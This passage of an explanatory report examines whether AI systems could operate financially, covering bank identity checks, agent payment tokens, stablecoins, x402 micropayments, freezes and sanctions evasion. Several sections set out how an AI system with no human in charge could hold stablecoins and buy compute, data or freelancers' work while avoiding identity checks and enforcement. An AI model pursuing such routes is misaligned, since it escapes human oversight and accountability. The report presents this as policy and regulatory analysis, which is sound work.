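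The checks continue after the account opens. Suppose Ben told the bank to expect $20,000 a month from clinics, but the company instead receives $400,000 from strangers and sends it abroad the next day. Monitoring software flags the payments and an analyst reviews them. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report, which it must keep secret from Ben. The bank may also close the account, and the secrecy rule can prevent it from fully explaining why. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

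### Why banks do the policing

In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe banks as conscripted by governments. Countries write the FATF's standards into law. A country whose banks ignore these rules risks being put on an international blacklist, so its regulators punish banks that break them, and those banks punish their staff. One senior banker told the researchers that the usual response to a lapse was to "reach out and throttle an underling".

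Banks that fail to guard against money laundering can face severe punishment. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department found that for more than six years the bank had not automatically monitored 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. One group of launderers moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave its employees gift cards. A regulator also capped the size of TD's American retail business. The cap may have worried other banks more than the fine did, because a cap continues to restrict a bank after the fine has been paid.

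Fear of such penalties makes banks wary of customers who bring in little money. Suppose a small company's account earns a bank $300 a year, but the company is unusual in a way that requires checks costing $500 a year. The bank loses money on the account even if the company is honest, so it has a reason to refuse. In 2023 a US Treasury review found that profitability was the main factor when banks dropped whole categories of customers, known as de-risking. Those affected included charities working in war zones and small money-transfer firms.

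The cost of checking customers could be a serious obstacle for companies with unusual structures. If an LLC's operating agreement defers to a computer program, the bank would probably need a lawyer to review it, which could cost more than the account would ever earn. AI could lower the cost of both checking and applying, which might make some small customers worth serving.

### Twelve shell companies look for a bank

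The Global Shell Games researchers also tested how banks treat risky customers. This time they formed 12 real companies and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks. The list included the headquarters of every bank they could find on the SWIFT network, which carries messages about international transfers, and a sample of branches. They emailed each bank three times, at least three months apart. The emails contained no false information but did not mention that they were part of a study.

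Findley and colleagues varied the risk mainly through the country where the company was formed. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested a risk of corruption, Pakistan a risk of terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles a risk of tax evasion. Some emails stressed that the owner would not reveal his identity. Stated revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

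Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. A demand for secrecy or a link to Pakistan made them more likely to ignore or refuse the request, and less likely to offer an account on any terms. Most of the other differences in risk had little effect, and the amount of revenue had no statistically significant effect. About a third of the banks that asked for identity documents did not say they had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough.

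The 2021 version of the study concluded that banks generally do not assess customers' risk. Findley and colleagues call banks "moderately responsive to risk" in the later abstract accompanying their data, but stress that the effects are small. The milder conclusion is fairer, because refusing a company whose owner insists on secrecy is a response to risk, and probably the correct one. The researchers' better criticism is that banks mostly just accepted or refused customers, when the rules expect them to examine riskier ones more closely. They suggest this is because large organisations rely on standard procedures that leave little room for judgement.

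Most of the missing replies probably had nothing to do with risk. Before the experiment, the researchers sent the banks harmless questions, and about 75 percent ignored those too. As in the earlier experiment, an emailed offer might have led to more questions later.

If banks follow a standard checklist, an AI-run company may pass without anyone asking how it makes decisions, as long as it has a human who can produce the right documents.

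### The last place that asks who owns a company

The Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners, and soon afterwards it was preparing to spell out banks' duty to identify those owners (Sanneh, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, 2026). The IRS asks for only one responsible party, rather than a list of owners. That leaves banks as the main place where an American company's human owners have to be identified.

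Bank files are a poor substitute for a register because they are scattered among thousands of institutions, and an investigator has to know which one to ask. FinCEN can circulate a suspect's name to many banks at once, but only in cases of terrorism or significant money laundering. An unpaid supplier would need to sue before it could demand the records.

On May 19, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14406 (White House, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, 2026). Much of the order concerns financial services for immigrants without permission to live or work in the United States. It also gave the Treasury 90 days to propose stronger checks so that banks could "reasonably identify the nominal and beneficial owners of accounts". The order does not require banks to verify every customer's citizenship (Cooley, *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System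 Integrity, Fintech Innovation*, 2026).

FinCEN published its proposal on November 17, about three months late. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it would make three changes:

- Banks would not have to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. FinCEN had already waived this requirement in February, and the proposal would make the waiver part of the rule.
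- Banks would have explicit permission to ask about owners' immigration status and right to work when other signs of risk justified it.
- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when identifying an owner.

The waiver makes sense because repeating questions to the same company achieves little. But it would not help someone who runs a dozen small projects through a dozen LLCs, because each LLC is a new customer.

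The change to identification numbers could exclude people who run legitimate businesses. An owner without a Social Security number could get a tax number for her company using her individual taxpayer number, but the bank would not accept her individual number as identification.

Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports the Treasury's view that the proposal cuts unnecessary burden and strengthens the fight against financial crime. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed the flexibility the proposal would give banks. But none of the three changes would require banks to confirm that the person named as owner is the real owner, and nominees exploit that weakness. WilmerHale also warns banks that a future Congress, administration or state government may investigate why they asked about immigration and what they did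 with the answers. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

### How an AI agent pays with someone else's card

None of these rules prevents a verified customer from letting software spend money. Visa and Mastercard both announced services for this in April 2025. Both services use tokens, substitute card numbers that work only under certain conditions.

Suppose Ben wants an AI agent to buy a printer for less than $200. He adds his company's card to the agent's service, and his bank confirms that he is the cardholder, perhaps with a fingerprint or a code sent to his phone. The card network then issues a token tied to that agent and to Ben's limits. When the agent finds a printer, it gives the shop the token. The network matches the token to the real card, and Ben's bank approves or declines the payment. The shop never sees the card number, and Ben can cancel the token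 without replacing the card.

Banks have used AI to judge payments since American Express built a system to help authorise credit in the 1980s. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) argues that the new development is AI starting payments as well as judging them, which it describes as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

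They worry that an AI agent may make different choices when given the same instruction twice, while a payment system has to follow fixed rules and a completed payment may be impossible to reverse. They would therefore separate the work into three layers. The agent interprets what the customer wants, searches and compares prices. A separate system with fixed rules decides whether the customer has authorised the payment. The ordinary payment rail then moves the money. In Ben's case, the agent could choose the wrong printer but could not raise its own limit.

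A spending limit does not prevent every mistake. If Ben's limit applies to each purchase, the agent could buy three $190 printers separately without breaking it. Ben would have authorised the agent without approving those purchases. Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026) quotes the note's conclusion that authorisation of this kind "raises questions about traceability, consent, and liability under existing legal frameworks". The headline overstates the note's position, since Davidovic and Tourpe discuss how to make such payments safer and explicitly avoid recommending a policy.

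Under American consumer law, a bank must usually refund most of an unauthorised transfer from a personal account. The rules define such a transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer" without authority. An AI agent is not a person, so a bank could argue that whatever the agent does is the customer's own act, while the customer could reply that nobody authorised the extra printers. The card companies can settle some of these disputes through their own refund rules. Ben's company could not rely on the consumer rule, which does not protect business accounts.

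Davidovic and Tourpe also worry about agents that behave alike. If thousands of companies let the same model manage their cash, one piece of bad news could prompt them all to move money out of the same bank within minutes.

### Know your agent

Card tokens work best when the shop, the bank and the network all recognise the agent. Otherwise they may mistake its purchases for fraud, because fraud software is trained on how people normally shop, and an agent might fill in a form in half a second at three in the morning. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* describes a similar problem with security checks, which often depend on a human taking some explicit action.

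"Know your agent" schemes try to solve this by giving AI agents credentials that other businesses can check. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, has proposed a digital credential that would prove an agent's identity, its authority and the organisation it works for (GLEIF, 2026). A supplier that received an order from Ben's agent could confirm that the agent represents his company and may spend $200. GLEIF has an interest in the idea because it would extend the use of its codes.

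A credential can show whom an agent represents without settling who pays for its mistakes. The company behind the agent, the firm that built it, the digital wallet provider and the bank might all have had some control over a bad payment. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) calls the division of responsibility among them unresolved. It also says that moving from identifying humans to identifying agents causes significant friction, partly because internet users expect more privacy than banks can allow.

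According to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, the IMF note calls for regulators to require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. This would make it easier to trace a payment to someone accountable. It would also exclude any agent with no person or company behind it, at least from banks and card networks.

### Can the agent be the customer?

An agent that spends Ben's money doesn't have to pass a bank's identity checks, because Ben already has. To open its own account, an AI system would have to pass them itself, and it has no date of birth, passport or Social Security number. Manfred reportedly has a bank account, but a human or an existing company probably passed the identity checks for it.

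An AI system could try to hold money through a company instead, but most of Bayern's structures would have trouble meeting the bank's rules. His LLC with 1,000 members might pass the ownership test without naming anyone, since no member would own 25 percent, and a zero-member LLC has no owners to name. Both would still need to name an individual with significant responsibility for running the business, and they have the same difficulty with the IRS's requirement to name a responsible party. The bank might accept a name without investigating, but anyone who named a person without that responsibility would be making a false statement to a bank, which can be a crime.

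Delaware's proposed AIC would have a similar problem, because its manager would be software. Someone at the company that owns it could probably act as the controlling person, since the owner has to step in if the software stops working. The federal rule was not written for such a company, and a cautious bank might decline the account.

### Invented people

AI makes it easier to fake a customer's identity. A fraudster can combine a real Social Security number with a made-up name to create what banks call a synthetic identity, or use a real person's details without permission. Image generators can produce a face or a convincing picture of a driving licence, and other software can imitate a person on a video call.

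Identity fraud was already common before these tools became widely available. In January 2024, FinCEN reported that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2021, or 42 percent, involved identity. Those reports covered $212 billion of suspicious activity, which includes failed attempts and transactions that may have been innocent, so the figure does not measure losses. In November 2024, FinCEN warned that reports of suspected deepfakes, meaning realistic media made or altered by AI, had been increasing since 2023, but it did not estimate how much money was involved.

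With a customer's consent, a bank can ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, birth date and Social Security number match. This catches many invented identities, but not a thief who has a real person's complete details. A bank can also compare live video of the customer with the photograph on an identity document. AI has weakened that test, so banks increasingly look for signs that software is feeding a fake picture into the camera. The chip in a modern passport gives stronger evidence, because the issuing government signs its data with a secret digital key. An image generator can copy a passport's appearance but cannot produce a valid signature. But many Americans have no passport, so a bank that required one would turn away many honest customers.

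Some false identities will pass a bank's checks, so the bank also monitors accounts after they are opened. It can look for several accounts opened from the same device, or for a florist's account that receives transfers all night and never pays for flowers. If it finds something suspicious, it may freeze the account and ask the holder to visit a branch with original documents. A fraudster can hire somebody to go, though this risks an arrest. An AI system that had opened an account under an invented name would also need a person to go, and would probably lose the money without one.

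## Does cryptocurrency remove the need for a bank?

An AI system can set up a cryptocurrency wallet by itself in less than a second, without a passport or a tax number, so Manfred's wallet is the least surprising part of ClawBank's announcement. A wallet can do some of what a bank account does, but AI agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which depend on a company. These tokens are meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The company issues them, keeps reserves to back them and can usually freeze them.

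### What controls a wallet

A wallet starts with a private key, which is a very long random number. Software uses the key to calculate a public address, which works like an account number. Nobody can practically work out the key from the address.

To send money, a program uses the key to create a digital signature for the payment. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. They cannot check whether a person or a program signed.

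Controlling money in this way is not the same as owning it. If a hacker copied the key and emptied the wallet, the AI system could not sue to get the money back. The firm that hosts the AI system's server might also be able to copy the key. And if the system lost its key, no bank could restore its access to the money.

### Where the identity checks come back

Most people buy cryptocurrency from an exchange, which must identify its customers much as a bank does. Exchanges are also the most common off-ramp, a service that converts cryptocurrency back into ordinary money. An AI agent that earns its tokens can avoid an identity check when it acquires them, but will face one if it needs to convert them into dollars.

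Some wallet providers check identity too. In the United States, a company that holds customers' keys generally has to identify them, while one that only publishes wallet software does not. Many AI agents use wallets whose keys a provider holds. The provider tops up these wallets from a central account, so the agents often act for a customer the provider has identified.

A stablecoin's issuer has the most power over it. The stablecoin is an entry in a ledger that the issuer's program keeps on the blockchain. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from the Treasury's financial crime and sanctions offices, explains that some issuers can block an address. The holder still has the key but can't move the tokens. Some issuers can also destroy the tokens and issue new ones to someone else,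 such as a fraud victim.

Stablecoins also depend on banks. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

### An AI agent with bills to pay

Suppose an AI agent runs a small translation company, earns 20,000 USDC a month and tries to manage without a bank account. Its monthly bills might look like this:

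| Bill | Amount | Can the agent pay in stablecoins? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $7,000 | Yes, if it chooses a host that accepts them |
| Data and online tools | $1,000 | Yes, from a growing number of sellers |
| One employee | $6,000 | Mostly no: federal rules require at least the minimum wage and overtime in cash or its equivalent, and the tax withheld from wages is due in dollars |
| Office rent | $2,000 | Only if the landlord agrees |
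| Federal tax on the profit | $840 | No |

The last three bills come to $8,840, a little over half the total. To pay them, the agent would have to convert stablecoins into dollars, and the exchange would ask who owns and controls the company.

The agent could reduce that amount by giving up the office and replacing the employee with Maya, a freelancer who accepts stablecoins. Maya would convert her pay into dollars to buy groceries, using an exchange that would check her passport but might learn nothing about the agent. The off-ramp identifies whoever converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, who may not be the person an investigator is looking for.

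Only the tax would then require dollars. A company that ignored it would eventually get in trouble with the IRS. If an AI system had no company and no human in charge, the IRS would struggle to find anyone to bill. Such a system might need little except computing power, which is one of the easier things to buy with cryptocurrency.

### Paying a cent at a time

Cards are a poor way to make very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard American card-processing charge of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. A seller who charged one cent for a web search would lose about 29 cents on each sale.

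The most widely used alternative for AI agents is x402, named after a code in the web's original design that means "Payment Required". It works like this:

1. The agent asks a website for some data.
2. The site replies with code 402 and a price, say one cent.
3. The agent signs a stablecoin payment with its private key and repeats the request.
4. A firm called a facilitator checks the signature, puts the payment on the blockchain and covers the network fee.
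5. The site sends the data.

The agent does not need an account with the seller and does not give a name. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, added x402 to some of its services, according to BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026). This should help websites charge agents, but it does not mean Amazon accepts stablecoins as payment for renting its servers.

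*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain run by the exchange Coinbase. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each, but most were not purchases from an independent seller. This is the most independent measurement, since the researchers work at universities and most other estimates come from firms with something to sell.

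They then traced where the money came from and where it went. In 21 percent of the payments, money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one group, somebody put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address returned 98 percent of the money it received to the original funder.

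Facilitators cover the network fees, which makes this kind of activity almost free. Fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Some of the payments between linked wallets may be a legitimate provider's internal bookkeeping, so Ling and colleagues call only the first 21 percent fictitious.

The exact amount of real commerce is unclear. It was at most $20.3 million, because the rest was provably fictitious, but only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from apparently independent payers to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. Of the 811 seller addresses in that catalogue, 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

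Even real purchases made through x402 may not involve AI, because ordinary scripts can use it too. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain monitoring company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. He judged that between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of this, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, came from AI agents. His test may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same thing at a fixed price, because it classifies them as scripts.

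Larger figures may be overstated. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by the industry investor a16z crypto, compares a published figure of $24 million over 30 days with about $3 million visible on the blockchain. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival system that Visa contributed to, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. The technology works, but AI agents were still spending very little through it in 2026.

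### Freezing the money

American authorities have frozen or seized large sums in stablecoins. In June 2025 the Justice Department asked a court to confiscate $225.3 million that it linked to investment fraud, and in February 2026 prosecutors in North Carolina announced a seizure of $61 million. The first case, *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, is named after the seized property, a stablecoin issued by Tether. As in the old cases against ships, anyone who wants the property back has to claim it. An AI system could not do that, so it could lose all its money in a freeze even if it had done nothing wrong.

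Criminals still use stablecoins despite the threat of freezing. FinCEN and OFAC cite a 2025 finding by the FATF, the body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, that most illegal activity on blockchains probably now uses stablecoins. Like other users, criminals want a steady price and a token that is easy to sell. Freezing works best on money that stays in one place, because criminals who act before the freeze can swap their stablecoins for a cryptocurrency with no issuer, such as Ether.

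The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, will require American stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens. It takes effect on January 18, 2027.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its main rule under the Act on October 21, 2026. WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that reserves must always be worth at least as much as the tokens in circulation. Issuers must test whether their reserves would still cover the tokens in a crisis, and may not pay holders interest. The rule should make stablecoins a safer place to keep money, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) notes that it leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate regulations.

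FinCEN and OFAC proposed some of those regulations in April. An issuer would have to investigate customers and report suspicious activity only when it deals with someone directly, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Most issuers deal directly with exchanges and other large firms, so this would leave out nearly everyone who holds the tokens. The duty to block and freeze would also cover payments between people the issuer doesn't deal with directly, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. The accounting firm BDO expects the final version to take effect by January 18.

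A second proposal, on checking customers' identities, has the same limit. Regulators considered making issuers identify every holder but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible, according to Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026). The translation agent could therefore still hold and spend USDC without giving a name. The government would rely on stopping the money after somebody noticed that something had gone wrong.

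The Act also restricts which stablecoins exchanges can sell to Americans, so that an issuer cannot avoid the rules just by moving abroad. Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026) reports that an August proposal would extend liability under the Act to exchanges, although it left questions about foreign stablecoins unanswered.

### Names that travel with the money

The "travel rule" requires financial firms to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient with a transfer. The FATF extended it to cryptocurrency in 2019. If Ana sends $5,000 of Bitcoin from her account at one exchange to Ben's account at another, the first exchange must tell the second who she is. If she sends it from a wallet she holds herself, there is no firm at her end to pass on her name.

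The American rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020, regulators proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers and explicitly applying the rule to cryptocurrency. They dropped the plan on November 6, 2026, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports, but existing duties remain. Regulators also proposed in 2020 that banks and money-transfer firms identify customers who dealt with self-held wallets. They withdrew that proposal in August 2024, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*.

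The United States has preferred to punish particular firms. FinCEN moved to cut the crypto exchange MEXC off from the American financial system on the same day it dropped the travel rule proposal (NewsBTC's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Crypto Travel Rule Expansion in Separate November Move* (2026)). It had done the same to Cambodia's Huione Group in October 2025, calling it a critical node for laundering stolen cryptocurrency, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*.

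The European Union is stricter. Since December 30, 2024, its travel rule has covered crypto transfers of any size between regulated firms. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-held wallet, the firm must also check whether the customer controls that wallet. Stablecoin issuers need authorisation to offer their tokens to the public in the EU, and several exchanges stopped selling Tether's USDT there because Tether lacked this authorisation. From July 2027, the EU will ban crypto firms from offering anonymous accounts.

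None of these rules stops one self-held wallet from paying another. They also work better for large payments than for small ones. An agent that spent $3,000 in one-cent payments would make 300,000 of them, each far too small to reach a threshold. Hodge points out that such payments would also overwhelm any system that flags customers for making too many.

### Tornado Cash

A government can punish an exchange or an issuer because each is a company. The Tornado Cash case tested what a government can do about a program that nobody controls.

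Anyone can follow money from one address to another on most blockchains. Tornado Cash, which three developers launched in 2019, hides this trail by mixing people's money. Suppose 100 people each deposit one Ether and receive a secret code. One of them then uses their code to withdraw one Ether to a new address. The program can confirm that the code is valid without revealing which deposit it belongs to, so an observer knows only that the money came from one of 100 people. Some users were thieves, while others wanted ordinary privacy, for example to donate without exposing their savings.

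In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the program's main contracts. After that, nobody could alter the contracts, switch them off or stop anyone from using them.

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said the mixer had been used to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses, and the website went offline. Use fell sharply but never stopped, because anyone with the right software could still reach the mixer's contracts directly.

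Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property", but the judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. They accepted that the Treasury had a real problem, but said only Congress could update a law written in 1977. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025.

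The ruling interprets one statute and applies to contracts that nobody can change, so it doesn't establish that governments can't sanction code in general. Ooki DAO's token holders could use administrator keys to change its software, and Circle can freeze USDC, so the same argument wouldn't help either of them much.

It also did not protect the developers. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the three, in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm argued that he had only written software and never held anybody's money. Prosecutors replied that he and his partners had run the website and profited from it while knowing that criminals used it. On August 6, 2025, a Manhattan jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to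 overturn the conviction, and prosecutors could seek a second trial on the remaining charges.

Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that the department would not approve new charges of this kind against developers whose software was truly decentralised and never gave them control of users' money. A later administration could reverse that policy. In 2024, a Dutch court had already sentenced another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed.

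People who run a mixer as an ordinary business have a weaker defence. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

The state could act against the people behind Tornado Cash but could not shut down its contracts, which are still running. If an AI system with no human in charge wrote and launched a similar program, prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

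### A bypass or a detour?

Some people expect cryptocurrency to become an alternative to banks as sellers price more goods in stablecoins. If the translation agent's server host took USDC, and the host's electricity supplier later did too, the money would pass through more hands before anyone needed dollars. There are early signs of larger purchases. TFTC, a Bitcoin publication, cites an analysis in which payments of $1 or more rose from 49 to 95 percent of the value sent through x402 on Base. But Ling and colleagues found that over half of the value on Base was fictitious, so the rise may partly reflect people moving their own money around.

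The opposite view is that cryptocurrency only postpones the identity check, because employees, landlords and tax offices still mostly want dollars. The companies that sell web searches and images through x402 also accept cards, as a16z crypto points out, so a group of people with a bank account gains little more than convenience from cryptocurrency. The three founders of the health charity would have little reason to go without a bank unless banks refused to serve them.

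An AI system with no human in charge gains much more from cryptocurrency. It can't open a bank account, but it can hold stablecoins and use them to buy computing power, data and freelancers' work. The argument that cryptocurrency is only a detour back to a bank is weaker for such a system, because it may never need to convert its stablecoins into ordinary money itself.

But it would still depend on the issuer. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the money sent through x402 was USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze. An AI system could hold Ether instead, but Ether's price can fall by 10 percent in a day, and nearly every x402 seller asks for USDC. If more businesses price their goods in stablecoins, more payments will bypass banks, which know their customers, and depend instead on a company that can freeze the money without knowing who owns it.

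## What does sanctions evasion show about how porous financial controls are?

Sanctions make it illegal to do business with a named person, company or government. Banks have more reason to refuse a sanctioned customer than almost any other, because the US Treasury can order American banks to close the accounts through which a foreign bank moves dollars. Even so, North Korea, Russia and Iran move billions of dollars a year. Their experience suggests that a determined evader can usually get around financial controls, but that doing so costs money and requires help that few small groups could find.

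### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion of Ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. The hackers had broken into a computer at Safe, the firm that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff then approved a transfer that looked routine.

Anyone could follow the stolen money on the blockchain, and Bybit offered a reward of 10 percent of any funds recovered, but neither made much difference. By early March the thieves had converted most of the Ether into Bitcoin, mainly through THORChain, a network that swaps cryptocurrencies without identity checks. In April Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that 68.6 percent of the money was still traceable, 27.6 percent could no longer be traced and 3.8 percent was frozen. Exchanges could freeze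 only what passed through their own accounts, and neither Ether nor Bitcoin has an issuer that can block it.

The thieves still needed someone to convert the Bitcoin into money a government can spend. Brokers charge a fee for this, so North Korea will have kept less than it stole, though how much less is not public.

### Other people's laptops

North Korea also earns money from citizens who work remotely for foreign companies under false names. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that they brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. A worker applies with a stolen or purchased identity, and the employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a helper keeps it switched on so that the worker can control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

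Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean IT workers from her home in Arizona for about three years. The workers she helped used 68 stolen identities and earned more than $17 million from over 300 American companies. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850. If that sum reflects what she earned, North Korea paid the person who took the greatest risk about 1 percent of the wages.

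In September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, but did not say whether that case was connected to the raids. They charged 14 people in all (Otto 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Researchers expect the disruption to be brief (iTnews, *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*), which seems likely because laptops are cheap and North Korea can recruit new helpers.

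These workers also provide some of the best evidence of what AI adds to evasion. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in job interviews. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used its model Claude to get and do jobs, although some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea used to have to train such workers for years, so AI has widened the pool of people it can use. But the scheme still needs real identities and someone in the US to plug in the laptops.

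The workers' pay needs laundering too. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that the Treasury accused two Russians of handling about $3.5 million each.

### Russia builds a payment network

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments cut off many of its banks and threatened foreign banks that helped them. Russian companies turned to banks in friendlier countries, including Kyrgyzstan. By July 2025 those banks were taking longer to process Russian payments, had doubled their fees and had stopped some transfers, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyrgyz Banks Tighten Restrictions on Russian Transactions Amid U.S. Sanctions Pressure* (2025).

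Others used Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that kept operating for almost three years after the Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022. On March 6, 2025, American and European police took down its servers and seized more than $26 million. Daryo's *US targets Kyrgyzstan's firm over role in Russian crypto sanctions evasion* (2025) explains that Garantex then used a new rouble-backed stablecoin, A7A5, to restore its customers' funds. A successor exchange, Grinex, took over much of the business. The American authorities say that Garantex had handled at least $96 billion since 2019. Comparing the seizure with that total makes it look misleadingly small, because the same money could pass through the exchange many times.

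A7A5 belongs to a larger payment network called A7, which the Moldovan businessman Ilan Shor founded in 2024 with Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank. Britain's National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026) describes how a typical payment works:

1. A Russian importer buys a promissory note from A7.
2. A7 already has money outside Russia, in the bank accounts of shell companies that it calls "sub-agents".
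3. One of those companies pays the importer's foreign supplier, and A7 produces a false invoice to explain the payment.

No bank transfer leaves Russia, so the supplier's bank sees only a payment from an obscure company in another country. A7's staff create websites and email addresses for these companies and answer banks' questions on the companies' behalf.

A7 claims to have settled more than $86 billion in its first year, a figure it has an interest in exaggerating. The network has also had to keep changing routes. By one estimate, about $8 billion had passed through a single Kyrgyz trading company by April 2025, and that company no longer exists. By August 2025, 78 percent of A7's transactions went through China, and A7 has since expanded into Nigeria and Zimbabwe.

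On October 1, 2026, the Treasury designated A7 a "significant transnational criminal organization". Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7* (2026) explains that this could let the government bar American banks from any transfer involving A7's sub-agents. But there are hundreds of them, and A7 can form more. Two weeks later, three of Russia's most senior officials joined A7's board (The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026)).

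Promsvyazbank's chairman said in August that turnover in the A7A5 token had reached nearly $140 billion, while the analytics company Elliptic had found that sanctions had almost stopped its use. Both claims can be true, because the bank gave a running total and Elliptic was describing recent activity, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, concluded that they could not. 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) puts the fall in trading at 96 percent.

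FinCEN puts the total higher still, at $179.1 billion or more by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026). None of these totals measures trade, since one token can change hands hundreds of times. RUSI's podcast *Episode 4* explains that A7A5 also works partly as a bridge from roubles into Tether's USDT. So even a token that a hostile state supports depends partly on USDT, which Tether can freeze.

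### Huione changes its name

Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Cambodia, sold its services to criminals. It combined a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace where scammers could hire money launderers. FinCEN found that it laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37 million from North Korean thefts.

Huione survived each attempt to shut it down by moving to another name. FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026) gives the sequence:

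- **March 2025.** Huione Pay, the payment company, lost its Cambodian licence but told a journalist in May that it was operating as usual.
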